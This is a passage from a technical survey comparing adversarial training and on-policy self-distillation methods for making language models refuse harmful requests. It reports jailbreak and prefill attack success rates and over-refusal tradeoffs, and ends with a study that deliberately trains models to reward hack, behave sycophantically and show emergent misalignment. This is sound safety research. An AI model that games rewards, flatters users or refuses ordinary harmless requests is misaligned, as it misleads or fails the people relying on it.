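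They used two different losses on harmless prompts. For Llama 2, they trained on the answers in a public dataset of conversations, with cross-entropy. For Llama 3, they used

KL( original model || trained model )

on the same kind of data. Both losses amount to forward KL. What changes is the anchor, which is the dataset's answers in one case and the model's own earlier predictions in the other.

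If a dataset answer begins with "Sure" and the original model starts that way 30% of the time, cross-entropy pushes the model's score for "Sure" up by 0.70 at the first step. The KL loss has no effect until the model's predictions differ from the original model's. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore expected KL to preserve ability better than cross-entropy when the dataset's answers are worse than the model's own.

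They report that the KL loss generally gave better results, but their published tables can't confirm this because each model was trained with a different loss. Llama 3 lost about 0.01 on MT-Bench (scored from 0 to 1) and Llama 2 lost about 0.05, a gap that could come from the models rather than the losses.

Dékány and colleagues did train one model, Zephyr 7B, with each loss:

| LAT retain loss | MMLU | XSTest questions answered | At least one attack succeeds |
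|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.2% | 98.8% | 100% |
| KL | 55.4% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Cross-entropy | 22.9% | 38.4% | 52.5% |

The KL run kept nearly all of the model's MMLU score and most of its helpfulness, but its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 81.0% to 50.3%. At least one of seven attacks also succeeded on nearly every harmful request. The cross-entropy run was much more robust, but its MMLU score fell below the 25% expected from guessing. The two runs could reflect the same tradeoff between robustness and capability, since Dékány and colleagues found that small gains in LAT's robustness came with large losses in helpfulness, which made it hard to tune. Cross-entropy doesn't always do this much damage. Dékány and colleagues' own run of CAT used it and scored 54.5% on MMLU, with at least one attack succeeding on 67.5% of requests.

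The evidence that KL gives a better balance is therefore weak, but KL is still a sensible default because it avoids training a strong model to imitate weaker answers.

### Noise, paraphrases or both

Dékány and colleagues added paraphrases to the perturbation set to cover reworded requests. Their method, MixAT, applies embedding noise to a persuasive rewording of the request in half of the training batches and to the plain request in the other half. They compared MixAT with CAT, which uses only noise, and with training on paraphrases without noise.

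Each cell below gives the share of safe XSTest questions the model answered, then the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one attack succeeded.

| Model | Untrained | Noise | Paraphrases | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 98.8% / 100% | 50.0% / 67.5% | 94.0% / 77.5% | 74.0% / 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.0% / 90.0% | 48.4% / 82.5% | 84.4% / 70.0% | 40.0% / 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.2% / 100% | 52.4% / 92.5% | 71.6% / 85.0% | 40.4% / 15.0% |
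| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.8% / 100% | 42.0% / 82.5% | 92.0% / 100% | 47.2% / 7.5% |

Only the combination of the two kinds of perturbation gave much protection against a determined attacker. The noise seems to have caused the refusals of harmless questions, since the paraphrase-only models answered far more of these questions in every case. One possible reason is that noise around a harmful request reaches the embeddings of harmless requests with similar wording, such as those in XSTest.

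All twelve trained models scored within three points of the untrained model on MMLU, but most of them refused about half of the harmless questions.

Dékány and colleagues also varied the share of batches that used paraphrases, from 10% to 100%. On Zephyr, MMLU stayed between 55.8% and 56.3%, while XSTest compliance ranged from 41.2% to 93.6% with no clear trend. Chance probably explains much of the variation in XSTest compliance. Three models trained with identical settings but different random seeds answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the XSTest questions, although all three had a worst-case attack success of 12.5%. Comparing over-refusal based on a single training run can therefore be badly misleading.

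The perturbations also had to be updated as the model changed during training. When the researchers generated all of them in advance, against the model as it was before adversarial training, worst-case attack success rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

MixAT changes only an adapter, and scaling down the adapter's weights after training can recover some of the lost helpfulness. Multiplying the weights by a number between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the robustness with little loss of utility, but the model began to refuse too much when the multiplier was above 1.

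### Prompts from a diffusion language model

A model that resists an optimized attack may still answer the same request when it is translated into another language or put in the past tense. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but start from too few kinds of prompt. Its method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more prompts to start from.

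An ordinary language model predicts a response from a prompt. A diffusion language model instead fills in missing text anywhere in a passage, so it can also propose prompts that would naturally lead to a given response. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviours and kept the 16 that worked best against the model in question. They then added embedding noise to these prompts during training. The loss is

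L = E[ max ( ln p(harmful answer | x + δ) − ln p(refusal | x + δ) ) ] + λ KL( original model || trained model )

where the maximum is over δ, x is a generated prompt, and the KL term is an average over a retain set of ordinary conversations. The noise has no effective size limit, only a fixed number of search steps.

Hu and colleagues prove that the expected loss on generated prompts differs from that on real harmful prompts by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible size of the loss and ε is the average total variation distance between generated and real prompts. If M = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two losses differ by at most 0.2. The result explains why better generated prompts should help, but it doesn't guarantee safety. They don't estimate ε, and log-probabilities have no upper limit on their size unless the researchers impose one.

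They tested the models on 100 harmful requests with five attacks. In the table, a request counts as broken under "Any attack" if at least one attack succeeded.

| Model and training | Any attack | Generated prompts | XSTest answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 100% | 98% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 94% | 94% | 44.4% | 61.9% |
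| Llama 3 8B, MixAT with optimized suffixes | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, generated prompts without noise | 88% | 23% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 36% | 32% | 46.4% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 100% | 99% | 74.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, CAT | 93% | 92% | 54.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, MixAT with optimized suffixes | 75% | 75% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, DAT | 18% | 14% | 46.4% | 77.3% |

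On Llama, DAT was far more robust than CAT and no less helpful. Refusing at random couldn't produce this result, because three of the five attacks try each request about a thousand times. But DAT and CAT each lowered Llama's XSTest compliance by nearly 20 points, so it refused about three in ten of the questions it would have answered before training. On Qwen, DAT was less helpful than CAT, and its ARC-Easy score fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

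Most of DAT's advantage comes from one attack, which uses prompts from the same kind of generator as the training data. On the other four attacks, success rates on Llama were 0–8% for DAT and 0–13% for CAT, and CAT was slightly better on two of them. The harmful requests came from a different benchmark, so the model had not just memorized its training prompts, but a test with prompts from an unrelated generator would be more convincing. The five attacks also don't include translation or past-tense rewording, the weaknesses that motivated the method.

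The model trained without embedding noise answered more XSTest questions than DAT and resisted generated prompts slightly better, but random changes to the text still broke it on 88% of requests. As in the MixAT results, noise was necessary for broad protection and seemed to make the model refuse more.

XSTest figures can't be compared between these papers. Dékány and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B answered 98.0% of the questions before adversarial training, while Hu and colleagues report 66.0% for the same model. The difference must come from how they ran or scored the test.

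### Robustness at equal compliance

Hu and colleagues also varied the weight on the KL term and the number of search steps, and plotted resistance to generated prompts against XSTest compliance. DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance tested. Even when its compliance was close to the original model's, DAT was about as robust as the earlier methods at their usual settings. A developer could therefore avoid most of the over-refusal by accepting much weaker protection. However, the curve covers only the attack that most favours DAT.

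Raising the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16 cut their success rate from 54% to 22%, while XSTest compliance stayed around 40%. A wider perturbation set therefore does not necessarily cause more refusals, at least when the retain loss stays the same.

The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, then compared them at equal compliance. The first resisted 78% of the generated attacks and the second 39%. A model trained on a single effective prompt per behaviour resisted 46%. Gupta and colleagues also got the most protection from the hardest jailbreaks, but with many more refusals. Hu and colleagues' result is stronger because they held compliance equal.

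DAT also differs from the original CAT in its retain loss and cut-offs. Hu and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with KL in the retain loss, citing Sheshadri and colleagues and their own preliminary tests, and removed the cut-offs because this improved robustness. They did the same to their CAT baseline, so the changes don't explain DAT's advantage. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) keeps the cut-offs but makes them less strict, to preserve more of the model's usefulness.

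### Why the circuit-breaker score is not comparable

Hu and colleagues also tested circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, proposed as an alternative to adversarial training. The method changes the internal states that accompany harmful text, whatever prompt led to it. It uses two losses:

- On harmful text, it penalizes any positive cosine similarity between the new model's internal states and the original model's.
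- On a retain set, it penalizes the distance between the two models' internal states.

The first loss drives the model away from its earlier state, while the second is a consistency loss with a frozen anchor.

With circuit breakers, Llama 3 8B answered 67.2% of the XSTest questions in Hu and colleagues' tests, slightly more than the original model's 66.0%. Zou and colleagues had put XSTest in the retain set, so training held the model to its original internal states on the test questions themselves. The score therefore shows that the retain loss worked on those questions, but it is weak evidence that circuit breakers, unlike the other methods, avoid over-refusal in general. A fair comparison would need harmless prompts that were absent from training. Even with circuit breakers, Llama remained vulnerable to at least one attack on 94% of requests.

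### Giving more weight to hard examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, left the perturbations alone and changed how much each one counts. Instead of averaging the adversarial losses in a batch, their method, WARDEN, minimizes

T ln E[ exp( loss / T ) ]

plus a term that helps set T. This has the same form as FRPO's objective, but here the worst case is over nearby weightings of the training examples instead of nearby models. Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 4. Ordinary averaging gives the hardest one 25% of the weight. WARDEN gives it 31% at T = 10 and 87% at T = 1.

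The table shows results before and after adding WARDEN to existing methods. The learned version adjusts T gradually during training, and the other version recalculates it at every step.

| Model and method | Average attack success | Simple harmless requests answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO, recalculated | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% | 51.5% → 52.4% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO, recalculated | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% | 58.2% → 56.5% |
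| Llama 3 8B, CAT, recalculated | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% | 64.2% → 64.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT, learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% | 64.2% → 63.6% |

WARDEN can halve attack success with little loss of utility, as it did on Mistral, but it can also make a model refuse half of a list of harmless requests such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". In both bad cases, MMLU fell by less than two points. The paper's overall utility score averages the score on harmless requests with scores on three exam-style tests, so Llama's 35-point drop on harmless requests shows up as a drop of only nine points overall.

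## On-policy self-distillation: comparing the two KL directions for refusal

BCT trains a model on stored copies of its own refusals. In on-policy self-distillation, the model being trained (the student) instead writes a new response at each training step, and a second copy of the model (the teacher) supplies target probabilities for every token in that response. The teacher has some advantage, usually an extra instruction in its prompt, such as an order to refuse. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities should make it behave as if its own prompt contained that instruction.

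Three papers from 2026 used methods of this kind to compare forward and reverse KL in refusal training. Their results disagree, and no two papers measured the same things.

### How OPSA works

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced OPSA to reduce how much reasoning ability models lose in safety training. A common explanation for this loss, called the safety tax, is that the training responses come from people or other models, whose reasoning the trained model has to imitate. Fu and colleagues suspected that using responses fixed before training starts also contributes. Even if the model wrote those responses itself, they may not cover what it writes as it learns.

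Each training prompt has a label, harmful or benign. For a harmful prompt, the teacher's instruction includes the sentence "Your only allowed action is to refuse." For a benign one, the instruction tells the teacher to answer directly, without refusals or disclaimers. The benign prompts serve as a retain set. Each training step has three parts:

1. The student reads the prompt alone and writes a response.
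2. The teacher, whose weights stay frozen, reads its instruction, the prompt and the student's response, and gives probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The optimizer updates the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's at each position.

If the student starts answering a harmful request with "Sure", the teacher assigns a higher probability to a different first word. It may also assign a higher probability to switching to a refusal after "Sure", so the student can learn to recover from a bad start as well as to avoid one.

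Let π be the student, p the teacher with its instruction, and y_<t the response before token t. Fu and colleagues write the loss as

L = E[ Σ KL( p(· | y_<t) || π(· | y_<t) ) ], averaged over responses y from π

This is forward KL at each token, but their main experiments used an equal mix of forward and reverse KL.

### Choosing the instruction

If the instruction barely changes the teacher's behaviour, the student has little to learn. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 refusal instructions and used the one with the highest teacher flip rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that the frozen model answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. Measuring this rate requires no training.

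They checked this rule on three small models, with 96 harmful prompts and varying numbers of benign ones. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest.

| Flip rate of the instruction | Harmful answers, HarmBench | XSTest questions refused | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0% | 73.0% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| 71.3% | 11.4% | 9.8% | 24.8% |
| 77.5% | 5.1% | 9.3% | 23.5% |

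A higher flip rate led to a safer student on all three models. Fu and colleagues write that over-refusal did not rise with the flip rate, but on every model, the two stronger instructions led to more refusals of harmless prompts than the weak one did. The flip rate measures only how strongly an instruction makes the teacher refuse harmful prompts, so it can't predict whether the student will tell harmful prompts from harmless ones without the label.

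### Reasoning scores on five models

The main comparison was with ThinkSafe, an earlier off-policy method by Lee and colleagues. ThinkSafe has the model write refusals under a refusal instruction, filters out unsafe ones, and fine-tunes the model on the stored text with the instruction removed. Both methods used prompts from the same dataset.

Each cell below gives the average share of harmful answers, the average share of harmless prompts refused, and the average score on five tests of mathematics, science and programming.

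| Model | Untrained | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% / 1.7% / 51.7% | 19.0% / 14.8% / 44.3% | 15.4% / 6.4% / 48.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% / 0.2% / 71.4% | 13.8% / 4.6% / 67.8% | 3.9% / 11.9% / 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% / 0.8% / 84.0% | 1.1% / 8.1% / 83.3% | 1.9% / 6.2% / 86.6% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% / 0.7% / 61.2% | 42.0% / 13.9% / 57.6% | 32.3% / 6.3% / 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% / 0.3% / 73.0% | 10.0% / 8.0% / 71.1% | 8.8% / 4.1% / 71.8% |

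The average reasoning score across the five models fell by 3.5 points with ThinkSafe, 0.4 with OPSA, and 4.5 when the training responses came from a larger model. With OPSA, four of the five models also gave fewer harmful answers, and a different set of four refused fewer harmless prompts.

The average loss was small, but losses on some tests were larger. On MATH-500, Qwen3-0.6B fell from 75.7% to 64.1% with OPSA, nearly as far as with ThinkSafe. Most of OPSA's advantage came from one programming test, HumanEval, and one science test. Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score rose from 82.9% to 93.3%, though refusal training is unlikely to have improved its programming ability. The researchers cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, so a model that learned to reason more briefly could have scored higher for that reason alone.

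Besides using fixed text, ThinkSafe trains on the one token that appears at each position of the stored response, while OPSA compares full probability distributions. Only OPSA gives the teacher a helpfulness instruction for benign prompts, which may explain some of the difference in over-refusal.

OPSA was more robust than ThinkSafe to prefilled answers on all five models, and no attempt succeeded on the two larger Qwen models. Against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising the prompt, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five. After OPSA, human-written jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B succeeded on only 0.7% of attempts, but 61.6% of the requests succeeded at least once in 339 attempts.

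### Corrections in the first tokens

Fu and colleagues also measured where the teacher's predictions differ from the untrained model's. They sampled 500 responses from Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts and averaged the two KL directions at each token. The divergence was highest within the first ten tokens and faded after about the thirtieth. It was also high at particular tokens, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting marks that often begin a structured answer.

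Ordinary fine-tuning sums the loss over the whole stored response and gives these tokens no special weight. The divergence between teacher and student is close to zero wherever they already agree, so OPSA's updates concentrate on the tokens where they disagree, without needing labels for them.

After training, the OPSA student was closer to the teacher than the ThinkSafe student was, particularly in the opening tokens. This only weakly supports the explanation, because OPSA trains directly on almost the same quantity. The prefill results are more convincing, because prefill attacks work by controlling how the response begins.

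### Whose text and which direction

On-policy training and reverse KL are separate choices, though researchers often describe them as one. The first is about where the text used to compare the distributions comes from, and the second is about the direction of the divergence at each token.

A model's probability for a whole response is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so the logarithm is a sum. This gives

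KL( π || p ) = E[ Σ ln( π(y_t | y_<t) / p(y_t | y_<t) ) ], averaged over responses y from π

Given the text before it, each token y_t also comes from π. Averaging over that token turns each term of the sum into a KL divergence:

KL( π || p ) = E[ Σ KL( π(· | y_<t) || p(· | y_<t) ) ], averaged over responses y from π

Reverse KL over whole responses therefore requires the student's text and reverse KL at each token. Forward KL over whole responses requires the teacher's text and forward KL at each token, by the same steps with π and p swapped. BCT uses this second combination, but with a single stored token in place of the full distribution. The other two combinations are still zero when the student matches the teacher perfectly, but they don't equal either divergence over whole responses.

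Suppose a response to a harmful request begins with "Sorry" or "Sure", and after "Sure" the model can either switch to a refusal or continue complying. The teacher begins with "Sure" 5% of the time and switches to a refusal in 80% of those cases. The student begins with "Sure" 60% of the time and switches in 10% of those cases. After "Sorry", the two behave identically.

| Text from | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
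|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Student | 1.52 | 1.83 |

Computed directly from the three complete responses, forward KL is 0.77, matching the top-left cell, and reverse KL is 1.83, matching the bottom-right cell. OPSA's loss, as written, belongs in the bottom-left cell.

Training on the student's text rather than the teacher's gives twelve times as much weight to what follows "Sure", because the student generates that word twelve times as often. Training on the teacher's text seldom teaches the student to recover from a bad start. This difference may be why OPSA helps against prefilled answers.

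The equality holds for the value of the loss, but training programs usually treat the sampled response as fixed, so the update leaves out how changing the student changes the text it will write next. Dividing the loss by the response length, as some methods do, also breaks the exact equality.

### Changing only the source of the text

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the text's source. Many models refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Javanese or Swahili. In Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), the student reads a request in one language. The teacher reads the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in the original language. This anchors the student to the model's own better behaviour in English.

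Qin and colleagues trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested the model in ten languages. They used reverse KL throughout and sampled the text from either the teacher or the student. Each cell gives the attack success rate on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on school mathematics in eleven languages.

| Model | Untrained | Teacher's text | Student's text |
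|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.3% / 63.9% | 10.4% / 60.4% | 5.9% / 63.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.7% / 64.9% | 9.9% / 75.5% | 10.0% / 74.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22.0% / 11.0% | 8.9% / 10.6% | 2.5% / 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2% / 56.0% | 2.9% / 55.9% | 2.0% / 58.1% |

Training on the student's text made two models considerably safer than training on the teacher's, and made little difference to the other two. It also preserved slightly more mathematical ability in three of the four. But training on the teacher's text lowered mathematics scores by at most 3.5 points, while ordinary fine-tuning on safe responses written by GPT-4o lowered Llama 3's score from 56.0% to 20.8%. Whether a model trains on its own text or another model's seems to matter more here than whether the text is freshly generated.

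The information given to the teacher also mattered a great deal. Llama 3's score on a multilingual knowledge test stayed at 48.2% when Qin and colleagues showed the teacher the English request and reasoning instruction, but fell to 18.6% when they showed it a ready-made refusal instead. The student still wrote its own text in the second case, so on-policy training can evidently do serious damage if the teacher is given poor information.

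### Forward and reverse KL in OPSA

In an appendix, Fu and colleagues report training Qwen3-0.6B with forward KL, reverse KL and an equal mix of the two. In each case, they trained on text the student generated and kept everything else the same.

| Divergence at each token | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 11.83% | 10.25% |
| Reverse KL | 13.55% | 8.49% |
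| Equal mix | 15.42% | 6.41% |

Forward KL was the safest, and a mix of forward and reverse KL refused the fewest harmless prompts. Fu and colleagues chose the mix because they consider needless refusals the failure users notice most. They suggest that forward KL suppresses harmful answers more aggressively, while reverse KL better preserves helpful behaviour.

The mix lies outside the other two losses on both measures, whereas that explanation would put it between them. The two rates add up to about 22% in every row, so each one-point gain in safety came with roughly one more point of over-refusal. The three losses may have reached different points on the same tradeoff curve.

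The differences are also small. On XSTest, forward KL and the mix differ by about 12 of the 250 safe questions, and each loss was trained only once. MixAT, the adversarial training method that combines noise and paraphrases, produced much larger differences in XSTest compliance when only the random seed changed. Fu and colleagues did not compare reasoning scores for the three losses, so we can't tell from the ablation which one has the lowest safety tax.

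### The opposite result in ten languages

Qin and colleagues also used the student's text to compare the directions on two larger models, and found that reverse KL was the safest. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over ten languages, on MultiJail and on translated requests from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset.

| Model and test | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MultiJail | 12.79% | 10.85% | 10.04% |
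| Qwen3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 9.53% | 8.02% | 7.62% |
| Llama 3 8B, MultiJail | 2.67% | 2.38% | 2.03% |
| Llama 3 8B, PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.84% | 2.62% | 1.78% |

The order is the same in all four rows, so chance is a less likely explanation than in the OPSA ablation. Qin and colleagues conclude that reverse KL is well suited to transferring refusals between languages because it concentrates on the teacher's most likely behaviour.

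The comparison may not be entirely even, though. The reverse-KL figures come from the full method, which gives some tokens more weight, and the paper doesn't specify whether the forward-KL runs used the same weighting. Without this weighting, reverse KL scored 3.33% for Llama 3 on MultiJail, worse than the 2.67% for forward KL. It would still have beaten forward KL on the other three tests.

### Possible reasons for the conflict

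Part of the disagreement may come from Qin and colleagues counting invalid responses (unintelligible or irrelevant ones) as successful attacks, along with harmful ones. After training with reverse KL, Qwen3 8B gave invalid responses to 61% of the Swahili requests in MultiJail and unsafe ones to less than 7%. Invalid Swahili responses alone therefore account for about 6 of the 10 points in its average attack success rate. The 2.75-point gap between the two KL directions could reflect how well the model writes Swahili. Invalid responses can't explain the results for Llama 3, which rarely gave them.

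The anchors also differ. OPSA's teacher is told that the prompt is harmful and instructed to refuse briefly, so its distribution is narrow. MSD's teacher has to determine whether the request is harmful, and for Qwen3 8B it still failed on 5.7% of MultiJail. Reverse KL penalizes the student less than forward KL does for dropping those occasional failures.

The student's initial refusal rate may also matter. If the teacher refuses with probability 0.99 and the student with probability π, the forward KL gradient raises the student's log-odds of refusing with strength 0.99 − π. For reverse KL, the strength is π(1 − π) times the gap between the teacher's and student's log-odds.

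| Student's probability of refusing | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.15 |
| 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Forward KL pushes the student toward refusal much harder than reverse KL when the student almost always complies, but reverse KL pushes harder when the student already refuses fairly often. Untrained Qwen3-0.6B gave harmful answers to 83% of HarmBench requests, whereas the models in the multilingual test failed on about a fifth of MultiJail prompts. This difference in starting points would favour forward KL in OPSA and reverse KL in MSD. Neither paper tests this explanation, and an optimizer that rescales gradients would change the size of the effect.

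Qin and colleagues compared the KL directions only on attack success, so the two papers do not conflict on over-refusal. They trained on safety queries without OPSA's separate set of benign prompts, so nothing in the loss directly protected ordinary helpfulness. Reverse KL might have achieved its lower attack success by refusing more harmless requests, or it might have produced less over-refusal as well.

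### The case for reverse KL in PolicyAlign

*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang et al., 2026) gives the usual argument for reverse KL: a safe student must avoid responses that are unlikely under the teacher, which reverse KL penalizes most, but it need not reproduce every acceptable response the teacher might give. The argument depends on unsafe responses being rare under the anchor, as the example with models A and B in the first section showed.

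Wu and colleagues give the teacher a written safety policy and train the student to follow it without seeing it. A stronger model writes harmful requests that would violate the policy. They keep the requests for which the student most prefers its own response to the teacher's, then train with reverse KL on the student's text. Their main experiments include no forward-KL run, so they don't test the argument about KL direction.

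The method still did well. The table compares it with supervised fine-tuning on safe demonstrations and with putting the policy in the untrained model's prompt. Each cell lists average attack success, then XSTest compliance.

| Model | Untrained | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuning | PolicyAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.3% / 92.0% | 8.2% / 68.8% | 5.6% / 73.2% | 4.7% / 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.5% / 94.4% | 19.3% / 85.2% | 8.0% / 81.6% | 7.0% / 88.8% |
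| Qwen2.5 14B | 23.9% / 96.4% | 7.5% / 82.4% | 3.7% / 80.0% | 3.0% / 90.4% |

PolicyAlign lowered XSTest compliance by 2 to 6 points, while fine-tuning lowered it by 13 to 19. Average scores on knowledge, science and mathematics tests rose slightly with PolicyAlign and fell by 3.5 to 5.8 points with fine-tuning. PolicyAlign did this without any benign training prompts, but its training lasted only 50 steps.

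The students also ended up safer and more helpful than the untrained model with the policy in its prompt. A student that perfectly matched a frozen teacher could not have done this. PolicyAlign's teacher is a running average of the student's weights, so it can improve as the student does.

Updating the teacher during training has risks too. When Qin and colleagues blended 1% of the student's weights into the teacher at each update, the same rate as in PolicyAlign, the attack success rate against Qwen3 8B on MultiJail rose from 10.0% to 12.0%. At 5%, it rose to 35.5%, and the model's score on the knowledge test fell by more than eight points. This resembles confirmation bias in classifiers.

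### Giving safety tokens more weight

If refusal depends on a few tokens, the loss can concentrate on them. Qin and colleagues do this by multiplying the divergence at each position by a weight,

w = (teacher's certainty) × (1 − π(y*))

Here y* is the teacher's most likely next token and π(y*) is the student's probability for it. Certainty is 1 when the teacher puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads that probability evenly over its 32 most likely tokens. If the certainty is 0.9, the weight is 0.81 when the student gives y* a probability of 0.1, and 0.045 when the student gives it 0.95. The method then rescales the weights so that they average 1 over the response.

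GPT-4o labelled which parts of the students' responses were critical to safety, without seeing the token weights. Tokens in those parts averaged about 1.6 times the weight of other tokens, a fairly mild emphasis. Weighting still halved the attack success rate on MultiJail for Llama 2, from 5.0% to 2.5%, but only lowered it from 6.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5.

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) applies a similar idea to later fine-tuning, by constraining safety tokens to preserve a model's existing safety.

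### Restricting the loss to 50 tokens

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) takes a stricter approach and computes reverse KL over only 50 tokens, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The teacher is the model with a refusal direction added to its internal activations. This direction comes from the difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. The teacher refuses almost everything, including a question about how to clean a showerhead.

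Li and colleagues chose the tokens using the teacher's refusals of 160 harmless prompts. At each of the first few positions, they gave one vote to each of the 200 tokens whose probability the refusal direction raises most, and the 50 tokens with the most votes formed the set. When they used text from the ordinary model instead, the set for Llama 3 8B was mostly line breaks. The student learned to insert blank lines, and the attack success rate against it on one test rose from 1% to 75%.

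With the proper set and only 100 harmful training prompts, average attack success fell from 4.6% to about 1.5% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 2.9% to 0.9% on Qwen3 4B. The two Llama models improved less, from 5.3% to 4.1% and from 3.8% to 3.5%. No model's average ability score fell by more than 0.8 points. However, the untrained models already refused most of these requests, so the results are weak evidence of protection against strong jailbreaks.

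The teacher refuses almost everything, but the students did not learn to do this. On 805 ordinary harmless prompts, a search for refusal phrases flagged 2.7% of the Qwen2.5 student's responses, compared with 1.4% before training and 95% for the teacher. Most of these prompts don't look dangerous, so they are a much easier test than XSTest.

Li and colleagues argue that reverse KL is better for learning one clear way of refusing. Unlike Wu and colleagues, they tried forward KL, but they compared the two directions on mathematics and programming, not refusals.

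| Model | SafeSteer with reverse KL | With forward KL | Reverse KL over all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 59.0% | 58.2% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.8% | 49.5% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9% | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.5% | 43.6% | 43.2% |

Reverse KL preserved more ability on all four models, as did the restriction to 50 tokens. This doesn't confirm that reverse KL teaches refusal better, and the restriction itself may have put forward KL at a disadvantage. Over part of the vocabulary, neither formula is a true divergence. For a token v in the set, the two terms are

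- reverse KL: π(v) ln( π(v) / p(v) )
- forward KL: p(v) ln( p(v) / π(v) ).

The reverse term is lowest when π(v) is p(v)/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher says "sorry" with a probability of 0.9, raising the student's probability above about 0.33 increases this term. The forward term keeps falling as π(v) rises, even past the teacher's probability, because the loss omits the tokens that lose probability. The forward-KL runs appear to have used the same 50 tokens. If so, they rewarded the student for moving all of its probability onto refusal words.

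Another experiment by Li and colleagues supports this explanation. They rescaled the 50 probabilities to add up to 1, which removes any limit on the total probability the student gives the set. Attack success fell further on three of the four models, but average ability fell on all four, with the largest drop, 4.8 points, on Llama 3.2 3B.

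## The UK AI Security Institute's test: consistency training on misaligned models

Consistency training has mostly reduced jailbreaks and sycophancy in models that already behaved well on clean prompts. In a June 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, Africa and Mani instead applied seven consistency methods to 108 models that they had trained to misbehave.

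The methods generally reduced two kinds of misbehaviour and increased sycophancy. BCT and ACT had the largest effects, but the models trained with them scored close to chance on ability tests, which makes the effects hard to interpret.

### Four kinds of induced misbehaviour

A model organism is a model with a deliberately induced flaw. Africa and Mani made theirs by fine-tuning on narrow data. The last column gives the average rate of misbehaviour after this fine-tuning.

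| Misbehaviour | Training data | Test | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: scoring well without doing the task | Programming tasks with answers that exploit the scoring | 24 tasks, such as choosing between a strict and a lenient grader | 76.1% |
| Emergent misalignment: broad misbehaviour after narrow training | 3,000 answers giving risky financial advice | 56 open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world | 18.0% |
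| Sycophancy | About 20 arithmetic problems in which the model confirms the user's answer | Problems where the user's answer is wrong | 77.6% |
| Spurious correlation: relying on an irrelevant feature | 2,019 restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambiance coincide with praise | 4,279 reviews that break this pattern | 40.3% |

The sycophancy data contained no mistakes, because the users in it were always right. The models still learned to confirm whatever the user said.

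One hundred of the models came from inducing each flaw in five models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. The other eight were 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

### Three phases and seven methods

The experiment had three phases:

1. Fine-tune a model until it misbehaves.
2. Have it answer new prompts, and use a consistency method to choose or edit the answers. This phase involves no training.
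3. Fine-tune the model on the resulting answers, then measure the misbehaviour again.

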